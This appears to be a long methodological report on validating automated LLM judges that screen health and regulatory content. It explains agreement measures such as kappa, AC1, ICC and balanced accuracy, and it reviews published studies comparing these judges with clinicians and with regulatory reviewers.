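*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of rule-breaking by coding agents, attributes one judge's kappas of −0.01 and −0.02 on two rare kinds of violation to low prevalence. Low prevalence can push kappa towards zero but can't make it negative. On a pass/fail question, a negative kappa means that the judge flagged a smaller share of the violations than of the acceptable items. With so few violations, that could easily happen by chance. In a sample of 1,000 texts with two violations, a classifier that catches one and raises one false alarm has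 a kappa of 0.50, while one that catches both and raises no false alarms has a kappa of 1. Testing on more violations would reduce this instability, whereas switching to AC1 would only hide it.

Caution can also lower a classifier's AC1. In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) found that the judge configuration that caught the most errors in patient letters had the lowest AC1, because it raised so many false alarms.

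### Choosing between two classifiers

Sensitivity and specificity don't change with prevalence as long as the kinds of violation stay the same. However, one classifier may have higher sensitivity while another has higher specificity. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 1,000 AI responses, 83 of which were violations.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---:|---:|
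| Violations caught | 63 | 47 |
| Violations missed | 20 | 36 |
| False alarms | 133 | 69 |
| Raw agreement | 85% | 90% |
| Kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| AC1 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Balanced accuracy | 81% | 75% |

The kappa and AC1 values are calculated from the published counts. Judge B scores higher on raw agreement, kappa, AC1 and F1, even though it misses nearly twice as many violations as judge A. Judge A scores higher on balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which Collot and colleagues recommend.

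Balanced accuracy suits their purpose of comparing how often different models misbehave. For a release gate, however, it hides a decision about how to weigh missed violations against false alarms. Judge A catches 16 more violations than judge B and raises 64 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if missing a violation is worse than raising four false alarms. Balanced accuracy sets this weighting according to the proportion of violations in the data. With 917 acceptable responses and 83 violations, one miss lowers it as much as about 11 false alarms do. At the running example's prevalence, one miss counts as much as 24 false alarms. An organisation might accept that weighting for dangerous doses but not for missing disclaimers, so it should set the weighting itself.

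F1 has a similar problem. The classifier in the running example misses 40 of the 400 violations and has an F1 of 58%. A classifier that missed 160 but raised only 187 false alarms would have the same F1. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* therefore reports the number of relevant studies that each model wrongly discards, alongside F1.

### Measures for graded scores

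Many judges return a score from 1 to 5 rather than a pass or fail. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between the judge's score $c_i$ and the experts' score $x_i$. Signed error keeps the direction:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |c_i - x_i| \qquad\qquad \text{signed error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (c_i - x_i)$$

If higher scores mean better texts, a positive signed error means that the judge is lenient and a negative one that it is strict. Here are two invented judges scoring four articles:

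| | Experts | Judge C | Judge D |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Article 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Article 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Article 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Article 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| **MAE** | | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **Signed error** | | +1.0 | 0.0 |

The two judges have the same MAE, and judge D looks unbiased, so an organisation that looked only at the average score would prefer judge D. Suppose an article needs a 4 to pass. The experts pass only article 4, but both judges also pass article 3. Raising judge C's pass mark to 5 makes its decisions match the experts'. No pass mark does this for judge D, which ranks article 3 above article 4. A consistently lenient judge is often easier to fix than an erratic one, provided someone has measured the leniency.

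The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between texts. The version for absolute agreement is

$$ICC = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{texts}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{texts}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}$ is the variance due to one rater scoring higher than another overall, and $\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}$ covers everything else. The version for consistency leaves out $\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}$, so it ignores leniency. Judge C's consistency ICC is a perfect 1.00, while its absolute-agreement ICC is 0.77. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both, because a consistency ICC clearly above the absolute-agreement ICC is a sign of systematic bias. A paper that reports "an ICC of 1.00" without naming the version could be describing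 a judge that overrates every article.

The ICC also depends on how much the texts vary in quality. Suppose a judge has no overall bias and a residual variance of 0.5. Its ICC is 0.80 on texts whose true quality has a variance of 2, but 0.33 on routine output with a variance of 0.25, although its errors are the same size. *Reliability of 3D Lower Extremity Movement Analysis*, a study of motion sensors, warns of the same effect when the people tested differ greatly. A test set that mixes excellent articles with obviously terrible ones will therefore produce a high ICC.

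MAE doesn't have this problem, but an average can hide a few large errors. Bland and Altman's limits of agreement give a range that should contain about 95% of the differences, calculated as the mean signed error plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations. This method was used in 85% of the studies reviewed in *Statistical Methods Used to Test for Agreement of Medical Instruments*. For judge D, the range is about −2.3 to +2.3, which spans more than half the scale. The method assumes that the differences are roughly normal and equally spread across the scale. That is doubtful at the ends of a five-point scale, where a judge can't overrate a text that the experts gave a 5.

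For pass/fail verdicts, the signed error is the difference between the two flagging rates. The classifier in the running example flags 8.4% of articles and the experts flag 4%, so the classifier is strict overall. It also misses 40 violations, but its false alarms outnumber them.

### Breaking the results down

An overall agreement score averages over criteria that may have little in common. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three LLM judges on responses to users showing signs of psychosis, using seven criteria such as whether the response validated a delusion or failed to refer the user for help. The judges' overall kappas against the human consensus were 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56, but their kappas on individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. An organisation that needs to catch a particular fault should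 check the kappa for that fault.

The report should break down results by severity because harmful violations are usually a small part of the total. Suppose that 25 of the 400 violations could seriously injure a reader. A classifier with 90% sensitivity would miss 40 violations, which could include all 25. Because the numbers in this breakdown will be small, the report should give counts and confidence intervals. Even a classifier that caught all 25 could have a true miss rate of up to about 11% for dangerous violations.

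The results should also be broken down by how much the experts agreed. Suppose the experts were unanimous on 150 of 200 articles and split on the other 50, and two classifiers each match the majority on 180 articles, or 90%. The first matches all 150 unanimous verdicts and 30 of the split ones. The second matches 132 of the unanimous verdicts and 48 of the split ones, so 18 of its errors contradict every expert on the panel.

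Each of these figures should appear beside the experts' agreement with one another on the same articles, calculated with the same measure. In Bologna and colleagues' study, agreement among the physicians was 0.74 on the correctness of whole answers but only 0.24 on whether the answers communicated risks. A judge whose agreement with the physicians was 0.5 on both would agree with them much less than they agreed with one another on correctness, and much more on risks.

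### Whether matching human agreement is enough

Developers often go further and use the rate at which experts agree with each other as the pass mark. They argue that a classifier that agrees with experts this often is as good as another expert. Experts disagree with each other, so no classifier can agree perfectly with all of them. Organisations also accept one reviewer's signature, knowing that another might have decided differently. Pakull and colleagues cite a fact-checking system that agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of statements, while the two clinicians who agreed with each other most often did so on 88.5%.

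The argument is right that human disagreement limits the score a classifier can reach. The trouble is that agreement rates count disagreements without regard to what they are about. Compare the classifier in the running example with a second expert who makes exactly as many errors against the reference labels, again supposing that 25 of the 400 violations are dangerous:

| | Second expert | Classifier |
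|---|---:|---:|
| Dangerous violations missed (of 25) | 1 | 20 |
| Other violations missed (of 375) | 39 | 20 |
| Compliant articles flagged (of 9,600) | 480 | 480 |
| **Raw agreement** | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| **Kappa** | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| **AC1** | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The second expert and the classifier get identical scores on every measure based on total misses and false alarms, even though the expert overlooks missing disclaimers and the classifier approves 20 articles that could injure someone.

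The comparison can also be unfair in the classifier's favour. Suppose again that three experts are each right 80% of the time, with unrelated errors, so their majority is right about 90% of the time. Any two of them agree on 68% of texts. A classifier that is right on only 73% of texts would also agree with the majority on 68%. It would appear to match human agreement despite being clearly less accurate than any of the experts, because it was compared with a more reliable reference than they were. A fairer test leaves out one expert at a time and compares both that expert and the classifier with the consensus of the others.

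When experts barely agree with each other on whether a text communicates risks, a classifier that agrees with them to the same degree has learned very little. The organisation should rewrite that criterion before automating it.

A sensible minimum is that the classifier agrees with experts on each criterion as often as experts agree with each other. Accepting it as a replacement for expert review also requires evidence that it doesn't make dangerous errors more often than an expert would.

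### Decision-impact analysis

Decision-impact analysis replaces the experts' verdicts with the classifier's and counts the decisions that change. Pakull and colleagues applied it to German clinical texts and measured the changes differently for each type of output. For graded scores, they counted how often the automated judge chose a different category from the experts and measured the average direction of the change. For comparisons, they counted how often the winner changed. For pass/fail verdicts, they measured the share of serious errors that the judge missed.

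An organisation can carry out its own version in four steps:

1. Write down the decision that depends on the verdict, including any pass mark and what happens to a flagged text.
2. Apply that rule to each article twice, once with the experts' verdict and once with the classifier's.
3. Count the changed decisions separately in each direction, by criterion and severity.
4. Ask experts to re-examine the changed decisions without telling them which verdict came from the classifier, since some will turn out to be mistakes in the reference labels.

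The same classifier can have very different effects depending on how the organisation uses its results. If the organisation publishes every article that passes and deletes every flagged one, it publishes 40 violations and loses 480 sound articles, so 520 decisions differ from the experts'. If experts review all 840 flagged articles, they can restore the 480 sound ones, which takes about 140 hours at ten minutes per article. The organisation still publishes the 40 violations because nobody reviews the articles that pass.

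Now suppose the organisation uses the classifier only to choose between two generators, one that breaks a rule in 4% of articles and one that does so in 6%. The classifier would flag 8.4% and 10.1% of their articles. Collot and colleagues show that the difference measured by an imperfect classifier is the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). Here that factor is 0.85, so the measured difference is 1.7 percentage points instead of 2. The organisation still chooses the right generator if the classifier is equally accurate on both and the sample is large enough.

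Counting decisions also avoids exaggerating harmless differences. If the pass mark is 3 and the classifier gives a 5 where the experts gave a 4, the scores differ but the article is published either way. However, the count depends on the mix of texts in the test set, so an organisation that oversampled flagged articles needs to apply the sampling weights first.

### What to ask for

A vendor or a paper that claims a classifier can replace expert review should supply at least the following.

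| Item | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Who the experts were, what they judged and how their verdicts were combined | The same classifier can score very differently against a single expert, a majority or an adjudicated verdict |
| All four counts: violations caught, violations missed, false alarms, correct passes | Readers can calculate every pass/fail measure from them |
| Prevalence in the test set and in actual use | A half-and-half test set inflates kappa, precision and F1 |
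| Sensitivity and specificity, with confidence intervals | A perfect result on 30 violations is compatible with missing 10% |
| The share of flagged texts and of passed texts that are violations, at the prevalence in actual use | These are 43% and 0.44% in the running example |
| Raw agreement and kappa, beside the scores of a classifier that passes everything | 94.8% looks less impressive beside 96% |
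| For graded scores, MAE, signed error and the type of ICC | A consistency ICC hides leniency |
| Results for each criterion | A good average can include a criterion on which the classifier fails |
| Missed violations by severity, as counts | A sensitivity of 90% is compatible with missing every dangerous violation |
| Results for unanimous and split expert verdicts | Errors on unanimous verdicts are the hardest to excuse |
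| Human-human agreement on the same texts, with the same measure and the same kind of reference | A classifier compared with a consensus can appear better than the experts |
| Decisions changed in each direction, under a stated rule for passes and flags | The effect of an error depends on what the organisation does with the verdict |

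## How closely automated scorers have matched clinicians

In published studies, agreement between automated judges and clinicians ranges from near-perfect to little better than chance, depending largely on the task. Li and colleagues' review of 49 studies found agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 on structured documentation, such as summaries of patient records, and 0.64 to 0.79 on medical benchmarks. On diagnostic reasoning, the low end was 0.47, but the review gives the high end as 0.90 in one place and 0.71 in another. Because of this discrepancy, and because the review pools several measures of agreement, the order of the tasks is more reliable than the numbers. A separate review by Li and colleagues, covering 134 studies, also found moderate to strong alignment that varied greatly by task.

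A health article needs its doses compared with the approved label, which resembles a documentation task, and it needs someone to judge what a reader might do with the advice, which takes clinical reasoning. The same classifier could therefore agree closely with experts on some criteria and poorly on others.

### Checking text against a record

Croxford and colleagues (2025) tested AI judges on summaries of patients' electronic records. According to Genovese and colleagues, the judges and clinicians scored each summary on nine qualities, including accuracy, thoroughness and organization. Scores from OpenAI's o3-mini had an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with the clinicians' scores (95% confidence interval 0.772 to 0.854), and the median difference was zero. The model graded each summary in 22 seconds.

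A median difference of zero makes general leniency unlikely. The judge may still have given good scores to the few summaries with dangerous errors, because neither figure separates those from the rest. Adding worked examples to the prompt made GPT-4o a worse judge, and single judges that reasoned step by step or had extra training did better than juries.

VeriFact, the system whose test took clinicians 1,618 hours, retrieves relevant parts of a patient's file and uses a model to check whether they support a statement. Genovese and colleagues report that its best version matched the clinicians' reference labels on 92.7% of whole sentences and 88.8% of the shorter claims that a model had extracted from the text. Agreement among the clinicians ranged from 88.5% on short claims from AI-written summaries to 66.6% on sentences written by doctors. VeriFact often marked the doctors' sentences as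 unsupported because the doctors had drawn on information that wasn't in the file. A judge that checks health articles against a folder of guidelines would likewise flag true statements that the folder doesn't cover.

Other results on closed questions are similar. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the MedFactEval study, a jury of language models had a kappa of about 0.81 with the panel of physicians, compared with 0.67 for a single expert. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, a physician who didn't know whether a person or a model had made each diagnosis agreed with the automated evaluator on 96.5% of 200 cases. Most disagreements were about how specific a diagnosis had to be, such as "pneumonia" versus "possible lung infection or tumor progression".

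Agreement can fall sharply when a check is less mechanical. In another study that Genovese and colleagues summarise, Brake and Schaaf used Llama 2 to find contradictions within AI-written clinical notes. Its kappa with human reviewers was 1.00 for the patient's gender and 0.79 for age, but only 0.32 for body parts.

### Grading answers to surgical patients

Collaco and colleagues built a judge that more closely resembles a compliance classifier in use. It graded a Mayo Clinic assistant that answers patients' questions before and after procedures. The test set contained 1,285 real exchanges with 112 patients. Two physicians from a pool of three independently reviewed each exchange and settled disagreements by discussion. They first decided whether the question was within the assistant's scope, then whether the assistant had handled it properly, which gave four possible categories.

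The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, followed the same decision tree. Its prompt included worked examples and the approved medical guidance relevant to each question. The researchers refined the prompt on 132 questions that physicians had made up, then left it unchanged for the real exchanges. The judge's category matched the physicians' 93.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.852.

Merging the four categories into right and wrong gives the following counts:

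| | Wrong, according to physicians | Right, according to physicians | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Judge flags** | 322 | 50 | 372 |
| **Judge passes** | 35 | 878 | 913 |
| **Total** | 357 | 928 | 1,285 |

The judge in Collaco and colleagues' paper flagged 90.2% of the wrong answers and passed 94.6% of the right ones, almost the same rates as the classifier in the running example. The paper calls the 94.6% "sensitivity" because it treats a right answer as the positive case, but compliance reviewers would call it specificity.

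The main difference is that physicians considered 28% of these exchanges wrong, compared with 4% of the articles in the running example. For an organisation whose generator is wrong only 4% of the time, a judge with the same error rates would have a kappa of about 0.54 for right against wrong, down from 0.84, and about 41% of its flags would be correct, down from 87%.

The judge measured the assistant's overall performance very well. It rated 71.1% of the exchanges right, and physicians rated 72.2% right. The figures were close because the judge's false alarms and misses nearly cancelled out. If used as a release gate, it would have let through 35 of the 357 answers the physicians rated wrong.

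The researchers reviewed the 50 false alarms. In half of them, the judge had required a more specific answer than the physicians did. In another ten, it had flagged answers that sent the patient to emergency services without addressing the question. The researchers didn't review the 35 misses in the same way, although misses would matter more for a gate. The published counts show that in 23 of the misses, the judge approved an answer that physicians considered inadequate. In seven, it classified a question about the patient's care as out of scope and approved the way the assistant had handled it. The other five involved out-of-scope questions that the assistant should not have answered.

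Three features of the test probably made the judge's results look better or more certain than they would elsewhere. The "wrong" category included questions for which the assistant had found no information, and a missing answer is easier to spot than bad advice. Each patient contributed about 11 exchanges on average, and exchanges with the same patient tend to be similar, so the true confidence intervals are wider than the published ones. The assistant and the judge ran on the same model, so they could share blind spots. Collaco and colleagues recommend the judge for screening and setting priorities, with physicians still reviewing uncertain or safety-sensitive cases.

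### Advice without a single right answer

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) grades AI answers to health questions against criteria physicians wrote for each case, such as whether the answer gives the right medication and dose. GPT-4.1 marks each criterion as met or unmet. According to a review of 49 studies by Li and colleagues, GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.572 to 0.706 against physicians, while physicians scored 0.569 to 0.730 against each other.

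On these figures, GPT-4.1 agreed with a physician about as well as another physician would. But matching physicians is a small achievement at the lower end, where their agreement with each other on whether an answer met the criterion was little better than chance. A coin toss would score about 0.5 on this measure if the two labels were equally common.

MedHELM (2026), a benchmark covering many medical tasks, used a jury of models to score answers from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity. A review reports an intraclass correlation of 0.47 between the jury and clinicians, compared with 0.43 between clinicians. The jury's slightly higher correlation may come partly from averaging, which removes some of the random variation that remains in one person's scores.

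*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) reports much less favourable results from Rwanda. Community health workers there wrote questions they might ask a clinician, and five language models and local clinicians answered them. Six general practitioners from a district hospital then rated about 3,000 answers to 524 questions. They worked in two groups of three, each with two raters and a supervisor. The raters scored every answer from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, then discussed any scores that differed by more than one point.

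Five judges applied the same rubric: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1, MedGemma and GPT-OSS. The researchers called a judge equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its average score was within 0.2 points of theirs.

| Judge | Criteria on which it was equivalent (of 11) | General tendency |
|---|---:|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 | Mixed |
| MedGemma | 3 | Mixed |
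| GPT-5 | 2 | Harsh on 8 criteria |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | Lenient on 8 criteria |
| GPT-OSS | 0 | Mixed |

(The discussion section of the paper gives GPT-5 only one criterion.)

Even four out of 11 may overstate the agreement, because this test compares averages. A judge that overrates half the answers and underrates the other half by the same amount would pass. On individual answers, the average weighted kappa was only 0.22 between a judge and a clinician, compared with 0.32 between two clinicians and 0.53 between two judges. The judges were very consistent when they graded the same answers again, with a kappa of 0.90, so their disagreement with the clinicians wasn't mainly random.

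Combining the judges helped little. A plain average of all five was equivalent to the clinicians on one criterion. A weighted jury, made up mostly of Claude and Gemini, was equivalent on five, one more than Claude alone. However, the researchers chose the weights to bring the jury's average scores as close as possible to the clinicians', then measured the match on those same averages, so the jury would probably do somewhat worse on new answers.

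Every judge and every jury failed on demographic bias (bias by age, gender, race, ethnicity or income). Almost all the judges gave every answer a perfect score, although the clinicians marked some answers down. An organisation that relied on such a score would conclude that its articles had no demographic bias even if they did.

The clinicians were also biased, with odds of giving a higher rating 2.65 times as great when a person had written the answer. This preference was stronger than any tested model's preference for answers from its own family, so it may explain some of the gap between clinicians and judges. Longer answers attracted higher ratings from Claude and Gemini far more than from the clinicians, even though the prompt had told the judges to ignore length. Each standard unit of extra length multiplied the odds of a higher rating by 2.57 for Claude, 3.38 for Gemini and 1.20 for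 the clinicians.

MedGemma's average distance from the clinicians' scores was 0.24 points greater in Kinyarwanda than in English, and GPT-5's was 0.12 points greater, while GPT-OSS's was smaller. The strongest argument for the automated judges is their cost. Claude, the most expensive, cost about 12 cents per answer, compared with $9.17 for the clinicians.

Williams and colleagues contrast their results with HealthBench's, where GPT-4.1 was equivalent to physicians on all 34 criteria. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because HealthBench's macro F1 scores are based on individual verdicts rather than averages. The criteria were also very different. "States the correct dose" is a yes/no question about one case, while "aligns with medical consensus", scored from 1 to 5, requires the judge to determine what the consensus is. The Rwandan prompt contained no local guidelines, so the judges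 had only their training to draw on for Rwandan practice. An organisation building a compliance classifier would do better to copy HealthBench's narrow criteria and supply the documents experts would consult.

### Missing content and possible harm

Diekmann and colleagues (2025), whose three experts rated 1,080 AI-written answers on eight points, also tried out five openly available models as judges. Genovese and colleagues report how often the judges chose the experts' median label, averaged over the five models:

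| Criterion | Match with experts |
|---|---:|
| Grammar | 99% |
| Agreement with scientific consensus | 98% |
| Bias | 97% |
| Inappropriate or incorrect content | 95% |
| Likelihood of harm | 79% |
| Extent of harm | 70% |
| Missing content | 68% |
| Empathy | 49% |

The judges did worst on empathy and on criteria that require imagining something beyond the text, such as a missing warning or a patient following the advice. One model, Mixtral, matched the experts on missing content only 13% of the time.

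The high figures also need caution, because experts rarely gave the severe labels and a judge that found nothing wrong with any answer could have scored well. This makes the 97% for bias hard to interpret, since the Rwandan judges reported almost no bias and would have looked accurate on a set where bias was rare.

Diekmann and colleagues wrote 35 question-and-answer pairs in which the answer was plausible but contradicted medical consensus. The judges flagged nearly all of them, missing only a subtle mistake about how Kyasanur Forest disease spreads. This is good evidence that the judges can recognise a false central claim, but it doesn't show how they handle a sound article that omits one warning.

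In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a recent study of eye care, Bulla, Lavinsky and colleagues (2026) found the same split between accuracy and completeness. They collected 400 questions posted under YouTube videos and had four language models answer each one under four prompts. Two judges, Qwen3 and DeepSeek V3, compared every answer with a reference answer, and Llama 3.3 broke ties. A senior ophthalmologist and a resident then rated 640 of the answers.

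| Kappa | Jury and ophthalmologist | Jury and resident | Ophthalmologist and resident |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Empathy | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Completeness | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

On accuracy, the jury agreed with the ophthalmologist more closely than the resident did, but the ophthalmologist had also written the reference answers, which gave the jury some advantage. On completeness, the jury agreed with each doctor less than the doctors agreed with each other, even though the criterion only required an answer to address every medical question the person had asked. A compliance reviewer has the harder job of checking for warnings the person didn't ask about.

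The kappa of 0.79 for accuracy is also much weaker evidence for a release gate than it appears. The published accuracy rates imply that the jury marked 296 of the 6,400 answers (4.6%) as wrong. The researchers deliberately filled about half of the human-rated sample with these answers, so the doctors saw nearly all of them but only about 340 of the roughly 6,100 the jury had passed.

The jury and the ophthalmologist disagreed on 10.5% of the sample, or about 67 answers. Their average accuracy scores didn't differ significantly, so the disagreements may have been evenly split. If they were, the ophthalmologist considered about 33 of the 340 answers the jury passed wrong, or 10%. If the passed answers in the sample were typical, the same rate among all 6,100 passed answers would mean about 600 missed errors. The jury would then have caught about 260 of 860 errors, a sensitivity of roughly 30%.

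This estimate is rough and would change if the 67 disagreements were split differently. It still shows that a judge can have a high kappa on a balanced sample but miss most of the errors in everyday use.

In the Rwandan study, the model judges seemed to have less trouble with omissions. Williams and colleagues found that nearly all of them were too lenient about irrelevant content but not about missing information. However, the study compared average scores. A judge can deduct about the right number of points for omissions overall but take them from the wrong answers, so this finding doesn't contradict the other two studies.

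### Older and newer judge models

The main results come from several generations of models:

| Task and study | Judge | Experts | Judge against experts | Experts against each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record summaries (Croxford) | o3-mini | Physicians | ICC 0.82 | |
| Facts in clinical summaries (MedFactEval) | Jury | Seven physicians | Kappa 0.81 | Kappa 0.67, one expert against the panel |
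| Surgical patients' questions (Collaco and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Three physicians | Kappa 0.85 | |
| Eye questions, accuracy (Bulla and colleagues) | Jury of Qwen3, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 | Ophthalmologist and resident | Kappa 0.79 and 0.75 | Kappa 0.66 |
| Health conversations (HealthBench) | GPT-4.1 | 262 physicians in the whole project | Macro F1 0.57 to 0.71 | Macro F1 0.57 to 0.73 |
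| Mixed medical tasks (MedHELM) | Jury | 49 clinicians | ICC 0.47 | ICC 0.43 |
| Health workers' questions (Williams and colleagues) | Five models, including GPT-5 | Six general practitioners | Mean kappa 0.22 | Mean kappa 0.32 |

Developers have since replaced most of these judges, including o3-mini, GPT-4.1, and the Llama 3 and Mixtral models that Diekmann and colleagues tested. *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases* also tested models that have since been replaced. GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.758 with physicians' scores, and GPT-4o's had a correlation of 0.727. Four open models reached only 0.506 to 0.608, but even they did better than standard measures of textual similarity, which reached 0.240 to 0.406. Like a consistency ICC, however, correlation doesn't show whether a judge is consistently more lenient than physicians.

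There is little evidence that newer models agree with clinicians more closely. In Rwanda, GPT-5 scored more harshly than the clinicians on most criteria, and its scores were equivalent to theirs on fewer criteria than the much smaller MedGemma's were. A more capable model may notice real faults that clinicians overlook, or it may apply a stricter standard than they would. An agreement score alone can't distinguish the two, so clinicians would have to re-examine the disputed answers blind.

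*Clinician-Level Agreement Without Clinical Caution* (Philipp, 2026), one of two studies of more recent judges, introduces a German benchmark of 3,800 items annotated by ten practising physicians and nine language models. Gemini 3 Flash was the best of the models. As the title indicates, the models reached clinician-level agreement but lacked clinicians' caution. That combination is worrying for a release gate, because caution about doubtful cases is much of what an organisation pays reviewers for.

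In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues used models including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and MedGemma to judge whether answers to French medical questions meant the same as a reference answer. The verdicts depended on which source had generated the answer. An organisation that validates a judge on one generator's articles would therefore need to revalidate it after switching to another generator.

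Both studies used different material from the older studies, so they can't show how much of any change in agreement is due to the newer models. To find out, researchers would have to run new judges on the texts from an earlier study and compare the results with its expert labels. Organisations can do this with their own labelled articles each time a vendor updates a model.

### How well researchers have validated the judges

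Many automated judges have had little or no comparison with experts. Of the 49 studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, 13 used no human evaluators. The other 36 used a median of three. Twenty-one of them used one to four evaluators, ten used five to 19, and five used 20 or more.

A panel of only three physicians who read 1,285 exchanges can give a precise estimate of how well a judge matches those three. But clinicians can differ as widely as those in the cardiovascular study by Ferreira Santos and colleagues, so a judge's score could change a great deal with a different panel.

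Larger panels haven't produced more favourable results. HealthBench and MedHELM are among the five studies with 20 or more evaluators, and their agreement figures are among the lowest. Collaco and colleagues also cite a multicentre study by Shi and colleagues (2026), *Physicians and artificial intelligence diverge in evaluating large language models on real clinical cases*, which involved more than 400 physicians. Automated ratings generally leaned in the same direction as the physicians' but didn't fully reproduce their judgment of context and clinical detail. Shi and colleagues suggest using automated evaluators for triage or preliminary screening. These larger projects also covered broader and more open-ended tasks than the small studies, so panel size probably doesn't explain the lower agreement.

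Even fewer studies tested for bias. Li and colleagues found no such tests in 36 of the 49 studies (73.5%). Three studies checked whether the order of the answers affected the verdict, two whether judges favoured their own output, one whether they favoured longer text and one whether they treated demographic groups differently. These tests matter because, in the Rwandan results, the judge closest to the clinicians overall also strongly favoured long answers and missed demographic bias.

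Most of the evidence also comes from one company's models. GPT models served as judges in 36 of the 49 studies and were the only judges in 27. Most of the published agreement figures are therefore indirect evidence at best for an organisation that uses a different model.

No study in the review tested whether judges rate the severity of errors correctly or whether their verdicts stay stable over time. An organisation that uses a judge to approve or block content will therefore have to collect this evidence itself.

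## How closely automated scorers have matched regulatory and legal reviewers

Researchers have compared automated scorers with clinicians far more often than with regulatory and legal reviewers. Comparisons with regulatory and legal reviewers are harder to set up because a regulatory verdict depends on facts that the text doesn't contain. A clinician checking a statement about what a drug does would usually reach the same answer in London as in New York. A regulatory reviewer also needs to know who is publishing the statement and where, whether the product is a medicine or a supplement, whether the readers are patients or doctors, and what evidence the company has on file.

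### One claim in two countries

Suppose an online pharmacy's website says, "Wegovy helps adults with obesity lose weight." Wegovy is a prescription drug. Trials support the claim, so a clinician would approve it in either country.

In the United Kingdom, the sentence is a violation. CAP (2026), the committee that writes the British advertising code, explains that the Human Medicines Regulations 2012 prohibit advertisements likely to lead to the use of prescription-only medicines. Rule 12.12 of the code also bars companies from advertising these medicines to the public, though it doesn't cover material for doctors. Better evidence or an extra warning wouldn't make the sentence compliant, because the pharmacy may not promote the drug to these readers.

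In the United States, companies may advertise prescription drugs to the public. Reviewers there check whether the sentence agrees with the approved label and whether the page gives enough space to risks, so the same sentence could pass, though the rest of the page can still change the verdict. According to Mondaq's *What To Watch* (2026), the FDA objected to a Wegovy advertisement with the tagline "Live Lighter" and the phrase "now you can", arguing that the advertisement as a whole misleadingly presented this form of the drug as an improvement on other approved drugs of its type. *What To Watch* calls this "thin logic", so specialists can disagree even with a regulator's verdict.

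Whether a claim is allowed also depends on the product's legal status. NutraIngredients' *AI clampdown on ‘faux-zempic’ claims* (2025) describes British rulings against food supplements that advertisers had compared with weight-loss injections. The comparison implied that the supplements worked like medicines, and the advertising code doesn't allow claims that a food can treat disease.

Deleting the drug's name from the pharmacy's page may not be enough either. CAP's list of common breaches includes "weight-loss injection", "pen", "GLP-1" (the type of drug) and pictures of branded injection pens. Consumer research in ASA's *How people interpret ads relating to prescription only weight loss medicines* found that people recognise such advertisements from a mix of signals, and a classifier that reads only text would miss any that appear in pictures.

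Suppose the organisation in the running example validated its classifier under American rules and wants to publish the same 10,000 articles in Britain. If 100 of the compliant articles promote a named prescription drug to the public, they become violations under British rules, and the total rises from 400 to 500. The classifier still passes 95 of those 100, so it catches 365 of the 500 violations. The change in rules alone lowers its sensitivity from 90% to 73%.

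Each reference label needs to specify a country, an audience and a product status, because the rules that apply depend on all three. The classifier needs the same information.

### Consent forms and FDA rules

Consent forms for clinical trials are a relatively easy test for an automated scorer, because the FDA has published what they must contain. In *InformGen*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) built a system that drafts these forms from trial protocols. They used GPT-4o to check the drafts against 18 rules taken from FDA guidance: two on the purpose of the research, two on its duration, five on procedures and nine on risks.

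Some of the rules only require the judge to find a piece of information in the form, such as the approximate number of participants. Others require judgment. Under one, a form need not describe every possible risk, especially if a full list would overwhelm the reader, so the judge has to decide which omissions are acceptable.

Human annotators checked the drafts for 100 of the 900 trials, answering "Yes", "No" or "Partial Yes" for each rule. GPT-4o, the automated judge, used the same three categories in this comparison. On procedures and risks, its true positive rate was above 80% and its true negative rate was above 85%. This means it caught more than 80% of violations if a violation counts as the positive case, or more than 85% if a met rule does.

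Whether a violation or a met rule counts as the positive case matters more for the sections on purpose and duration, where the true negative rate was noticeably lower than the true positive rate. Wang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o was stricter than the annotators. That follows if a violation is the positive case, but if a met rule is, the same gap means that GPT-4o missed violations.

"Partial Yes" must be merged with "Yes" or "No" before two rates can describe the results, and a release gate should normally treat a half-met rule as a failure. The choice may have a large effect. When GPT-4o could answer only "met" or "violated", it scored a simpler drafting system as meeting 82% to 90% of the rules on procedures and 73% to 75% of those on risks. On the 100 trials scored with the third category, both the annotators and GPT-4o rated that system's compliance in these sections at little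 more than half of InformGen's. Many of the "met" rules may have been only partly met, although the 100 trials could also have been harder than the rest. An organisation should validate its judge with the same answer options that it will use in practice.

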